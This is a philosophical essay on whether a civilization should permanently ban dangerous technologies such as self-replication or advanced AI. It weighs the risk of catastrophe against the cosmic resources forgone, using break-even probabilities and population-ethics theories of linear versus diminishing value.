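# Diminishing returns to cosmic resources and the cost of permanent technology bans

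## What a permanent ban gives up and how much risk would justify one

A permanent technology ban is a civilization's decision never to develop, or never again to use, a technology it judges too dangerous. The idea comes up mostly in the study of existential risks, which are events that could end humanity or ruin its long-run prospects. If such a ban held, humanity would survive, perhaps very happily, but it might also never spread far from Earth, leaving almost all the matter and energy within its reach unused.

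People disagree about how bad it would be for a civilization never to settle other stars. On some moral views, a galaxy of flourishing lives is billions of times better than a planet of them, so the civilization would lose nearly all the value it could have had. On others, a free and happy society around a single star already has most of what makes a future good, and more stars would add little.

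Safety and scale conflict because the dangerous technologies overlap so much with the ones a civilization would use to expand. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, he put deliberate misuse of self-replicating nanotechnology first, with badly programmed superintelligence and engineered pathogens not far behind. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilization could settle every galaxy it can reach, and their plan relies on self-replicating machines and artificial intelligence. Automated factories take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors. About six hours of the Sun's output then launches the probes, each carrying a 30-gram device that builds copies of itself on arrival. A ban on self-replication or on advanced AI would rule out this plan. It might leave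 slower ones open, since Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship with human couples and an onboard factory is also a self-replicating probe, though a very heavy one. So the resources a "restrained civilization" (one that survives but has permanently given up certain powerful technologies) could still use depend on what exactly it bans.

### Where the question came from

The modern argument starts with *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003). Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so each second of delay in spreading through space means that more than ten trillion good lives never happen, on the paper's most cautious count. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still care more about making sure humanity eventually spreads through space than about getting there quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could cause or prevent a delay of only years or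 decades. Cutting the risk of never getting there by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

That is an argument for patience but not for permanent bans, because of how Bostrom had defined existential risk. Both early papers define it as a risk whose bad outcome would destroy intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 2002 paper used the term "crunch" for a catastrophe in which human life goes on but never develops into anything much greater. Bostrom considered even a worldwide dark age endurable, provided that it ended. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in 2013, redrew the categories and listed "permanent stagnation" beside extinction as a class of existential catastrophe. Permanent stagnation covers futures in which humanity survives but never reaches technological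 maturity, meaning roughly the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible.

By that classification, a civilization that avoids an existential catastrophe through a permanent ban has caused another one. But whether the ban "drastically" curtails the civilization's potential depends on what potential means. If it means technological capacity, a permanent ban curtails it drastically almost by definition. If it means value, the answer depends on how much value the unused resources would have added, which people disagree about.

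Bostrom recognized part of this problem. His argument needs a way of adding up value that doesn't count one person's welfare for less because many other happy people exist. He allows that one component of the good might be diversity, which a growing population produces at a declining rate. A similar conclusion would still follow if some other significant component kept adding up without such a decline. This leaves open what to conclude if every significant component has diminishing returns.

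### The break-even probability

In a simple model, a civilization has two options. It can adopt a permanent ban and get a safe but restrained future, or it can develop without restriction. Unrestricted development leads to the full future with probability 1 − p and, with probability p, to extinction or something equally worthless, such as replacement by machines whose existence has no value.

Put extinction at 0 and the full future at 1. The restrained future then has some value s, its "value share": the fraction of the full future's value that it retains. The expected value of each option is:

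- permanent ban: s
- unrestricted development: (1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

The options are equally good when s = 1 − p. Solving for p gives the break-even catastrophe probability:

**p\* = 1 − s**

If the actual chance of catastrophe is higher than p\*, the ban is better. If it is lower, development is better.

If someone thinks the restrained future would be nine tenths as good as the full one, then s = 0.9 and the break-even probability is 0.1, so a catastrophe risk of 11 percent would justify the ban. With s = 0.5, the break-even risk is one half. With s = 10^-22, a value that will matter later, p\* is a decimal point followed by twenty-two nines. Someone with that value share should prefer unrestricted development even if the chance of surviving it were one in 10^21, which is about 2,500 times smaller than the chance of correctly guessing one randomly chosen second from all the time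 since the Big Bang.

Bans are harder to justify under this formula than they may seem. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent should choose the ban only if the restrained future keeps more than 90 percent of the value. Someone could believe that the first star system is worth vastly more than the second, or even half of the total value, and still fall well short of that threshold. Whether s is 10^-22 or 0.001 makes no practical difference to anyone who isn't nearly certain of catastrophe.

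The model also assumes that the ban removes all risk. A ban that left a 5 percent chance of extinction would be worth only 0.95 × s, and p\* would be higher. This assumption makes the effect of diminishing returns easier to see, but it also overstates the ban's value.

### Why value is measured by gambles

None of this means much without a definition of "0.5", and value has no natural unit. It is easy to rank a restrained future above extinction and below the full future, but deciding how much risk to run requires more than a ranking.

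The usual solution is to define quantities of value through choices under risk. A future is worth half as much as the best one if it is exactly as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best one and extinction. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Forethought's essay on how hard it is to reach a near-best future, uses this definition. To find the value of any other future, one changes the odds of the gamble until it is exactly as good as getting that future for certain. If that happens when the chance of the best future is 70 percent, the other future is worth 70 percent as much as the best one.

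A theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justifies this. If someone's ranking of gambles is complete (any two can be compared), transitive, continuous and independent of components that the gambles share, then there is a scale of value on which the better gamble always has the higher expected value. The scale is fixed except for its zero point and unit, which can be chosen freely, as Celsius chose the freezing and boiling points of water for temperature. Forethought sets extinction with no morally valuable successor at 0 and a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1.

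Non-utilitarians can use the scale too, because a moral view can rank outcomes in this way and still forbid some means of bringing the best ones about. But the scale excludes views on which some futures can't be compared. Someone who says that no gain could justify any risk of extinction must either hold that the restrained future is already as good as the best one, or reject continuity, in which case no number s describes their view.

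This reasoning is close to circular if s is defined as the lowest chance of success at which the gamble is worth taking, because p\* = 1 − s then only restates people's own preferences. The formula is more useful when s comes from somewhere else, such as an argument that value is proportional to the number of good lives. It then turns a claim about ethics into a claim about acceptable risk, and people can ask whether they believe the result. They can also reason in the other direction, from a firm reaction to a gamble back to the moral theory. If a guaranteed wonderful society near Earth is worth less than half of the best future, then, as Forethought observes of such cases, one should prefer a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction. Many people will recoil from that, and much of the dispute is about how much their reaction should count against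 the theory.

The gamble scale also reflects attitudes to risk. Suppose someone thinks that a second galaxy of happy lives contains exactly as much good as the first, but hates staking everything on one gamble. On this scale, the second galaxy is worth less than the first. This isn't a problem when deciding about a ban, because that decision is itself a gamble. But it means that "happiness adds up" and "value on the gamble scale is proportional to resources" are different claims, and inferring one from the other requires an argument.

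The simple model treats the "full future", in which humanity survives with all the resources, as the best outcome. Forethought argues that survivors could easily waste most of what they had. Suppose that unrestricted development, if humanity survives it, leads on average to a future worth 0.5 on the scale, and that the restrained future is worth 0.4. The relevant value share is then 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, and the break-even risk falls from 60 percent to 20 percent. A restrained civilization might also waste its resources.

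### From resources to value

The value share s is different from the "resource share" r, the fraction of all reachable matter and energy that a restrained civilization uses. The resource share depends on physics and on what the ban allows, while the value share is a moral judgement. Two people can agree that a civilization confined to the solar system would use 10^-22 of what it could have reached, but one can put its value share at 10^-22 and the other at 0.9 because they disagree about the curve relating r to s.

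On the linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources a civilization uses well, so s = r. Someone would hold this view if they cared only about total happiness and thought two equally happy galaxies contained twice as much of it as one.

A curve is concave if each further unit of resources adds less than the one before. Someone who cares about the variety of cultures and ways of life might have a concave curve, because the ten-thousandth settled world is likely to resemble an earlier one more closely than the tenth did.

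A view is bounded if it sets an upper limit on value. One example is the view that the future is as good as it could be once humanity is free and secure and knows the laws of nature, no matter how many galaxies it later fills.

Diminishing returns alone do little to support a ban. If value grew only with the square root of resources, which is a steep falloff in returns by everyday standards, a civilization with 10^-22 of the resources would still get only 10^-11 of the value. A ceiling on value helps the case only if it is low enough for a restrained civilization to get near it. If even the full future would barely approach the ceiling, value would rise almost linearly with resources across the range humanity can reach.

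### How small the resource shares are

The quantity r is measured against the whole affectable universe, which is the region that something leaving Earth now could still reach at or below the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord introduced the term in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, even light sent today will never reach anything that is now more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calculates that about 17.5 billion galaxies lie within that distance, which he rounds to 20 billion because the count is uncertain, and he puts the number of stars between 10^21 and 10^23. Forethought uses the middle of that range, 10^22.

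A civilization that kept to one star system would thus have about 10^-22 of the stars, give or take a factor of ten. One that filled a single galaxy would have 5 × 10^-11 of them. One that lived on the sunlight reaching Earth would use only about 4.5 × 10^-10 of its own star's output, since Earth, seen from the Sun, is a disc 6,371 kilometres in radius at a distance of 150 million kilometres. Ord's rounded figures of 2 × 10^17 watts reaching Earth and 4 × 10^26 watts leaving the Sun give a similar fraction, 5 × 10^-10.

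Power gives a second way of working out the shares of the whole, and it doesn't quite agree with counting stars and galaxies:

| What the civilization uses | Power, from Ord | Share of total power | Share by counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's present power use | 1.2 × 10^13 W | 3 × 10^-34 | – |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10^17 W | 5 × 10^-30 | 4.5 × 10^-32 |
| One star system | 4 × 10^26 W | 10^-20 | 10^-22 |
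| One galaxy | 4 × 10^37 W | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^-11 |
| Affectable universe | 4 × 10^46 W | 1 | 1 |

The Sun's share is a hundred times larger when measured by power than by number of stars, partly because the Sun is brighter than most stars. The star count is also uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The galaxy in the table is the Milky Way, which is much brighter than the average galaxy.

Armstrong and Sandberg get smaller totals because they ask how far actual probes could travel. At 99 percent of the speed of light, their probes reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, at 80 percent 762 million, and at 50 percent 116 million. Their probes coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them down. Ord notes that coasting can reduce the reachable distance by up to half compared with craft that keep speeding up again, and the reachable volume is proportional to the cube of that distance. If the total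 were 116 million galaxies, one galaxy would be almost 10^-8 of the whole, about 170 times the share given above.

Such corrections hardly matter if value grows linearly with resources. The break-even probability for a civilization confined to one galaxy is at least 99.999999 percent, whether that galaxy is 5 × 10^-11 or 10^-8 of what is reachable. The corrections also matter little if value levels off within one star system, but they could matter if it levels off somewhere between one galaxy and a billion.

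Errors in some other assumptions could change the total more. Ord's limits hold if dark energy, whatever drives the accelerating expansion of the universe, keeps a constant density. If the acceleration didn't last, the number of reachable galaxies might have no finite limit, though Ord suspects that decaying matter and other civilizations would still keep the usable resources finite. Other civilizations could also have claimed part of the affectable universe already, which would make the total smaller and a restrained humanity's share of it larger. About 98 percent of all matter is dark matter or extremely thin gas between the galaxies, which may never be of use to anyone. Counting it as reachable would make one star system's share even smaller.

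### Long pauses compared with permanent bans

A temporary ban gives up the resources that move out of reach while it lasts. Ord estimates that the affectable universe loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, so a pause of a century would lose about 2 × 10^-8 of the resources, a million years about 0.02 percent, and 100 million years about 2 percent. On the linear view, value falls by the same fractions, so the same formula applies, with s equal to the fraction of resources that remains. If a century's pause removed the danger completely, it would be worth having for any catastrophe risk above one in 50 million. Removing one percentage point of risk would justify a pause of some 50 million years, which fits Bostrom's "over 10 million".

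Someone who would accept near-certain extinction to avoid a permanent ban should, by the same reasoning, accept an extremely long temporary ban to avoid a very small risk. These positions are consistent, but they make it very important whether a ban adopted as temporary would ever end. They also give almost no weight to the fact that everyone now alive would die during the wait. The calculation is quite different for those people, and *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting for their sake.

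## The case that value grows in proportion to resources

Suppose a hundred billion people live long, free and interesting lives around one star. Just as many people live equally good lives around a second star, so far away that the two populations will never affect or even hear of each other. The people in the second system don't enjoy their friendships or their work any less because the first exists. If the first society is good because of what its members' lives are like, the second seems to be good for the same reason and to the same degree. Each additional system would then add the same amount of value, through all 10^22 stars in the affectable universe.

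This replication argument is the simplest reason to hold the linear view, but it is incomplete. People who believe in diminishing returns can agree that lives in the ten-thousandth society are as good as any others for the people living them, and deny only that they add as much value to the universe as lives in the first. To rule out that position, one needs a reason to think that the value a life adds to the universe can't depend on how many lives there are elsewhere.

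### Ancient Egypt and the asteroid

That reason would come from separability, the principle that what is best to do in one region or period does not depend on how things go in unaffected ones. The best-known argument for it concerns ancient Egypt. On average utilitarianism, the best outcome is the one in which lives go best on average, so whether a new child improves the outcome depends on how well everyone else has fared, including people who died four thousand years ago. If Egyptologists found that the pharaohs' subjects were far happier than anyone had thought, a couple expecting a happy child might have to conclude that the child would make the world worse. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, credit this objection to average utilitarianism to Jeff McMahan and the Egyptian example to Derek Parfit (1984).

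Diminishing returns to total happiness don't have quite this result. If value always rises with the total, however slowly, adding a happy child always makes things better. But how much better still depends on how much happiness there was in ancient Egypt, and that matters whenever a choice involves risk.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) gives a case of this kind in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. World leaders decide, mostly for the sake of future generations, that a system for deflecting asteroids is well worth its cost. Scientists then discover that people from a now unreachable region of spacetime planted life on Earth, and that these people were numerous and had wonderful lives. If returns diminish steeply, the leaders should now care much less about asteroids, because the universe has already contained so much good. Beckstead finds this unreasonable,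 and it is hard to disagree. Steeply diminishing returns would also make the risk worth running to avoid a technology ban depend on how many aliens lived good lives long ago.

Beckstead's general principle, "Period Independence", treats history as a series of long periods, such as centuries. Setting aside cause and effect, how much it matters that one period goes well doesn't depend on how the others go. The value of a whole history is then roughly the sum of the values of its periods, so a civilization that lasts 100 trillion years is worth about a trillion times as much as its average century. Beckstead offers this as an approximation. People who care about variety, equality or steady progress will want to compare periods, and his main reply is that they would then face their own versions of the asteroid case.

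The Egypt objection doesn't establish separability between all people. As Tarsney and colleagues point out, someone might care about inequality between people who trade with each other or share a government. On that view, whether a child's birth is good can depend on the child's neighbours, which isn't absurd in the way that dependence on ancient Egyptians is.

For a decision about a ban, though, separability between distant regions matters most. Suppose value levels off completely within each star system, so that the trillionth inhabitant adds nothing. If the systems are separable from one another, their values still add up, and a civilization with a billion similar systems has a billion times the value of one. Beckstead suggests something close to this when he says that enlarging an existing society might do little good, while founding new and separate ones does a great deal. Anyone who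 rejects this conclusion has to say that distant settlements affect each other's value, perhaps because they all belong to one human story.

### Many centuries but not many galaxies

Some people feel that how long civilization lasts matters a great deal, but how widely it spreads does not. This view would favor a restrained civilization, which might last for billions of years around one star. The philosopher Kalle Grill has defended a theory that supports this view, in which a population's value is the sum of each generation's average wellbeing. Under this theory, doubling the size of every generation adds nothing, while doubling the number of generations can double the value.

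Tarsney and colleagues object that a version of the problem with the Egyptians remains. An ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child would have to consider the prosperity of her contemporaries in Egypt, whom she could never meet or hear of. Special relativity raises another problem, because observers moving at different speeds disagree about which of two sufficiently distant births came first. They could therefore disagree about which births belong to the same generation and about how good the universe is.

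The view can also favour a change that harms everyone. Suppose one generation contains two people with wellbeing 21 and 31, and the next contains one person with 11. The averages are 26 and 11, which sum to 37. If the person with 21 is instead born in the next generation, and all three people are worse off by 1, the averages become 30 and 15, which sum to 45.

Beckstead tests the feeling with cases about colonies. In one, Earth is about to become uninhabitable, and a colony would let civilization continue for another billion years. In another, the colony would flourish for a billion years alongside Earth. Most people think founding the colony is much more important when Earth is dying. But suppose the ship in the second case is so slow that its passengers, held in stasis, arrive only after Earth's last inhabitants have died. If it were much better for societies to exist one after another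 than at the same time, the slow ship would be much better than a fast one, and the delay would justify making the settlers' lives considerably worse, which hardly anyone would accept.

This shows that the cases should be treated alike, but not whether to raise the value of the extra colony or lower the value of the last one. Beckstead raises the value of the extra colony because he is surer that the last one matters. Someone who is surer that extra colonies matter little could lower the value of the last one instead.

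### Ceilings on value

Bounded views do explain one common reaction. If humanity had flourished for 100 trillion years, settling one final place for another billion years would seem less important than saving a civilization that is only a billion years old. Beckstead grants this but suspects that people are judging by proportions. He cites an experiment by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues in which participants preferred saving 4,500 refugees in a camp of 11,000 to saving 4,500 in a camp of 250,000.

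Beckstead then changes the case so that, after 100 trillion years, people discover they could flourish for another 10^80 years. If value is already close to its ceiling, this extension is worth almost nothing, which he finds very hard to believe. If the ceiling is much higher, it is unlikely to affect any decision people face now.

A defender of the ceiling could let it rise with what is possible, so that a civilization is judged by how much of its potential it fulfils. But then a civilization that lasts 100 trillion years could count as better than an equally happy one that lasts a billion years longer, merely because the longer-lived one passed up an even better option.

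Diminishing returns without a ceiling avoid some of these results, but they can lead to extreme caution. Beckstead considers a 90 percent chance of a great period, worth 100, and a 10 percent chance of a terrible one, worth −100. If past flourishing has cut the value of good periods by 95 percent and left the badness of terrible ones unchanged, the expected value is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5. A period certain to be worth nothing would be better than this gamble.

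### Harsanyi's theorem

Separability doesn't fully establish that value grows in proportion to resources either, because decisions about bans are gambles, and the value we use to compare gambles might not rise in proportion to total happiness.

The classic argument that it does is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets it out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Take a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries over outcomes, and suppose that:

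- the ranking of lotteries from better to worse overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory;
- for each person, the ranking of lotteries from better to worse for that person obeys them too;
- if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Then we can scale each person's utility, as measured by their preferences between gambles, so that the overall value of a gamble is the expected sum of everyone's utilities. Treating people impartially means giving them all equal weight.

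An example from the economist Roger Myerson shows why this rules out diminishing returns. In one lottery, decided by a fair coin, Ann and Bob both get utility 1 on heads and 0 on tails. In the other, Ann gets 1 and Bob 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. Each of them has a 50 percent chance of getting 1 in either lottery, so the lotteries are equally good for both and therefore equally good overall. But if value were a concave function of total utility, the second lottery would be better, because it guarantees a total of 1, while the first gives an equal chance of 2 or 0. Choosing the second for that reason would mean avoiding a risk to the total that makes no difference to either person's prospects.

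Many egalitarians reject the third condition because they prefer the first lottery, in which Ann and Bob always end up equal. This is a serious objection to Harsanyi, but it doesn't support diminishing returns to the total, because diminishing returns favour the second lottery.

Another objection, from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, is that utility derived from gambles might not be the same quantity as wellbeing, in which case Harsanyi hadn't really defended utilitarianism. Greaves replies that before decision theory, "wellbeing" didn't clearly refer to any one numerical scale, so Harsanyi was entitled to choose one. The objection matters less for bans, because break-even probabilities already use a scale based on gambles.

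The theorem's main limitation here is that it assumes a fixed population, but restrained and full futures differ enormously in how many people exist. Harsanyi (2008) notes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that maximizing the sum of utilities is equivalent to maximizing their average, except when analysing population policies. His theorem is compatible with either, and he preferred the average for comparing populations of different sizes.

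Later theorems go further. Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023), in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, begin with a choice like this one, again decided by a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Bob 7, Ann never exists |
| Option G | Ann 1, Bob 9 | Bob 1, Ann never exists |

The choice makes no difference to Ann. Bob exists either way, and G gives him an even chance of 9 or 1, which is clearly better than an even chance of 7 or 1. Yet the expected average is 4 under F and only 3 under G, so an average utilitarian has to choose F. Gustafsson and colleagues take it as an axiom that if an option gives better prospects to people who are certain to exist and leaves everyone else unaffected, it is better. Together with several other axioms, this implies that the value of an option is the expected value of

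**Σ [φ(uᵢ) − φ(c)]**

Here uᵢ is the lifetime wellbeing of person i, φ is an increasing function, and c is the "critical level", the wellbeing at which adding a person makes things neither better nor worse. If φ is concave, benefits to people who are already well off count for less. But n people who all have wellbeing u contribute n × [φ(u) − φ(c)], which is proportional to n. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas reach a similar result in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, without assuming expected utility theory at the social level.

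This is close to the strongest argument that value is linear in the number of people. Someone who believes in diminishing returns to the total has to hold that it matters whether Bob gets his good outcome on heads, when a million other happy people exist, or on tails, when he is alone. Critics can also reject the assumption that populations of any two sizes are comparable, which Gustafsson and colleagues acknowledge is contentious among philosophers.

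### More people instead of richer people

A civilization with more resources can support more people instead of making the same people richer. Value could therefore grow in proportion to resources even though, as critics of the linear view often point out, people get less and less from additional wealth.

Suppose a person's wellbeing is the natural logarithm of their resources, measured in multiples of what they need for a life barely worth living. Someone with 1,000 times that amount has a wellbeing of 6.9. If a civilization acquires a million times more resources and gives them to its existing members, each person's wellbeing rises to 20.7, so the total triples. If it instead creates a million times as many people, each as well off as before, the total grows a millionfold. In general, if each person gets a fixed amount k and has wellbeing u(k), then R resources produce a total of R × u(k)/k,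 which is proportional to R however sharply u flattens out.

In the example, total wellbeing is greatest when each person has only about 2.7 times the minimum, because spreading resources thinly supports many more people. This points towards what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of at least ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. The linear view doesn't require accepting this conclusion because, as Beckstead notes, one can add up the value of periods and still use a critical level. With a critical level of 5 in the example, the best allocation gives each person about 400 times the minimum, and value still grows in proportion to resources.

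The philosopher William MacAskill has pointed out that average utilitarianism also becomes roughly linear in resources if even one possible being's wellbeing can grow in proportion to its resources. A bigger population with the same average is no better on this view, but giving that being more resources raises the average. If a trillion people ever live and all spare resources go to this being, its wellbeing raises the average by a trillionth as much as it raises the total. That fraction is the same whether the being has one star or 10^22, so the one-star future still has about 10^-22 of the value of the larger one.

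It is unclear whether such a being is possible. It resembles Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gains more from resources than everyone else loses by giving them up. Parfit doubted that anyone could imagine, even dimly, a life millions of times more worth living than the best lives we know. MacAskill suggests such a life might be possible if wellbeing is proportional to someone's number of happy years and future technology can extend life indefinitely. Parfit thought huge populations were much easier to imagine than utility monsters, which makes adding people the firmer basis for the linear view.

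Value could grow faster than resources if a large civilization, arranged in the right way, were worth more than the sum of its parts. A restrained civilization would then keep an even smaller share of the value.

### Why the linear view favours delay

On the linear view, a civilization confined to one star system achieves only about 10^-22 of the value of one that expands across the cosmos, if both use their resources equally well. Almost any risk of extinction would then be worth taking to avoid permanent confinement.

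Many people see this as a reason to reject the linear view. Beckstead himself argues that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis lead to "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. He also argues that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, and says he has no solution.

But the linear view doesn't favour haste, since at Ord's rate of loss a thousand-year pause would lose only about one five-millionth of the reachable resources. Beckstead reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the years gained from reducing extinction risk with those gained from faster progress. He puts the expected length of the future at 10 billion years or more, so cutting extinction risk by one in a million gains at least 10,000 expected years. People could realistically speed up progress by only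 a few decades.

Suppose developing a technology now carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, and a thousand years of safety research would halve it. On the linear view, the options are worth:

- developing now: 0.8
- pausing for a thousand years, then developing: about 0.9
- permanent ban, confined to one star system: about 10^-22

The pause is clearly best if it ends. If there is a probability q that it becomes permanent, its value falls to about 0.9 × (1 − q), which is less than the 0.8 from immediate development once q exceeds one ninth. Someone with the linear view should support the pause if the chance of its becoming permanent is 5 percent, but at 15 percent should develop the technology immediately and accept the 20 percent risk of extinction.

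## The case that value levels off

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, describe a society they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any one time, on Earth or beyond it if they like, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they can choose among many different cultures. Science keeps advancing without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. MacAskill has elsewhere described a version of this society that never leaves the solar system and ends with the Sun in about five billion years.

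A civilization under a permanent ban could hardly hope for a better society than this one. Yet on the linear view, it would be right to give this society up for a gamble between extinction and a future that uses every reachable star, as long as the chance of that future was better than one in 10^22. MacAskill considers this the worst problem for classical utilitarianism.

Most arguments that value levels off start from a refusal to take such gambles. The refusal is easy to sympathize with, but how strongly it supports their conclusion depends on the odds.

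### What each refusal proves

Someone who refuses a gamble that gives the full future with probability q and extinction otherwise must think that s is greater than q, so their break-even probability is below 1 − q.

| Chance of the full future that someone refuses | What this implies about s | Limit on p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^22 | above 10^-22 | just under 100% |
| 0.001% | above 0.00001 | 99.999% |
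| 0.1% | above 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 50% | above 0.5 | 50% |
| 60% | above 0.6 | 40% |
| 90% | above 0.9 | 10% |

MacAskill's examples nearly all come from the top half of this table. Forethought uses the 0.001 percent gamble to make linear views look fanatical. Its *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises the odds to 0.1 percent and claims that, by common-sense intuition, no future is good enough to justify a 99.9 percent risk of painless extinction. It uses this to support the idea that common-sense utopia has "at least a significant fraction" of the best possible value. But refusing the gamble shows only that s is above 0.001. Someone with s = 0.002 would refuse it too, and should still prefer a 99 percent risk of extinction to a permanent ban.

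MacAskill also finds it wrong to give up common-sense utopia for a 10 percent chance of one 20 times the size and a 90 percent chance of extinction. On the linear view, that gamble is worth two utopias. If he is right to refuse it, a society 20 times the size is less than ten times as good, which is evidence of diminishing returns but very weak support for a ban. Going from one star to 10^22 stars takes about 17 twentyfold increases. If each increase multiplied value by just under ten, the full future would be worth nearly 10^17 utopias, and the break-even probability would still be almost exactly 100 percent.

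The claim that a ban keeps most of the value requires people to refuse gambles at something like 60–40. Supporting a ban against a 10 percent risk of catastrophe requires them to refuse a 90 percent chance of the full future, and far fewer people will feel sure about refusing that. MacAskill guesses that if value has a ceiling at all, common-sense utopia is more than halfway to it, which puts the break-even risk somewhere below 50 percent.

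People may also refuse the gamble just because near-term extinction would kill everyone alive, which has little to do with how much value the larger future contains. In a cleaner test, if the gamble failed, everyone now alive would still live a long and happy life, but nobody else would be born. Only the reluctance that remained in that case would be evidence that value levels off.

### Bounded total utilitarianism

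The simplest theory with a ceiling adds up everyone's wellbeing, as total utilitarianism does, and then bends the result:

**V = f(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ)**

Here vᵢ is the wellbeing of person i, and f is a function that always rises but never passes some upper limit. Forethought's example is the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which rises in almost a straight line from zero and then flattens towards 1.

Suppose the total wellbeing in common-sense utopia is one unit. With f(x) = tanh(x), the utopia has a value of 0.76 and the full future has a value of almost exactly 1, so a ban is worthwhile if the risk of catastrophe is above 24 percent. Stretching the curve a thousandfold, to f(x) = tanh(x/1000), lowers the utopia's value to only 0.001 and raises the break-even risk to 99.9 percent. The second function gives a ban little support, even though it also has a ceiling, because the utopia's value is far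 below that ceiling.

The ceiling can't be too low either. Forethought points out that if past lives had already brought the world close to it, humanity's survival would add little more value, and there would be no strong case for protecting the long-run future.

Because f always rises, this theory ranks outcomes in the same order as total utilitarianism when nothing is uncertain, so it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion. It differs only about gambles, where it is cautious about the total. Myerson's example of Ann and Bob counts against that caution. To avoid circular reasoning, the theory's supporters also need a reason to think that more happiness adds less and less value, other than the fact that people refuse gambles.

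### Variable-value theories

Value might level off because people matter more when there are few of them. In *Value and population size*, Hurka (1983) defended principles on which extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. People go to great lengths to save the last members of an endangered species, and Hurka thought something similar might be true of humans.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng later gave the idea a complete formula:

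**V = f(n) × average wellbeing**

Here n is the number of people who ever live, and f never falls as n grows. The theory is total utilitarianism if f(n) = n and average utilitarianism if f is constant. As Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021) explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion if and only if f has an upper limit.

If people in common-sense utopia live for about a century each, around 5 × 10^18 of them will exist over five billion years. If f is already close to its limit at that number, then under this theory more stars could increase value only by raising average wellbeing. In that case, s is roughly the average wellbeing under the ban divided by the average in the full future. If lives under the ban were 90 percent as good, s would be 0.9. If the banned technologies would have made lives ten times better, s would be 0.1, and the ban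 would be worth having only if the risk of catastrophe were above 90 percent.

The philosopher James Hudson objected that all such theories inherit a problem from average utilitarianism, in which whether adding a happy person makes the world better depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, showed that this isn't quite right with a counterexample called geometrism. It ranks everyone with a life worth living from the best off to the worst off. The first person's wellbeing counts in full, the second person's is divided by a number r slightly greater than 1, the third person's by r², and so on. People whose lives are worse than nothing go on a separate list, starting with the worst off. If r is 1.001, a population of equally happy people, however large, can never be worth more than 1,001 of them counted in full.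 Yet adding a happy person always makes the world better, no matter how well the Egyptians lived.

Sider didn't endorse geometrism. One problem is that it has extreme implications for distributive justice. With r at 1.001, a unit of wellbeing for the best-off person counts about 22,000 times as much as a unit for the person ranked 10,000th. Another problem is that if someone creates two hermits, how much one hermit's wellbeing counts relative to the other's still depends on how many Egyptians rank between them.

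More conventional versions have a different problem, which philosophers call the "sadistic conclusion". They imply that creating one person whose life is worse than nothing can be better than creating many people whose lives are worth living. Suppose a million people have wellbeing 100 and f is already at its limit, so only the average matters. Adding one person with wellbeing −10 lowers the average to 99.9999, while adding a thousand people with wellbeing 1 lowers it to 99.9. Bossert and colleagues prove that a wide class of theories must imply either the sadistic conclusion or the Repugnant Conclusion if inequalities within any fixed group stop mattering once the rest of the population is large enough. Geometrism avoids both because the few people at the top keep their full weight however many others exist, which is also why it treats everyone else so badly.

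The economist Dean Spears and the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson examine how quickly the curve could flatten. They argue that if we accept a very weak version of the claim that adding a life worth living isn't bad, along with plausible estimates of the size and welfare of the world's population over time, then two leading variable-value theories must be nearly identical to total utilitarianism and imply conclusions almost as repugnant. This doesn't rule out a curve that flattens much later, somewhere within the 5 × 10^18 lives of common-sense utopia. But many people were drawn to these theories because they wanted to avoid repugnant conclusions, and that no longer gives them much reason to believe in the curve.

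### Variety and duplicates

The billionth happy society might also add less value than the first because it would be so much like the others. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill that came out of joint work with Christian Tarsney, compares two worlds of the same size. In "Variety", everyone has an excellent life and hardly any two people are alike. In "Homogeneity", everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety.

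MacAskill thinks Variety is clearly better, but almost every standard theory implies that Homogeneity is. Raising everyone in Variety to the wellbeing of the best-off would benefit nearly everyone and harm nobody, so it seems to be an improvement. The result would have exactly the same number of people at each level of wellbeing as Homogeneity. If only those numbers matter, Homogeneity must be better than the original Variety.

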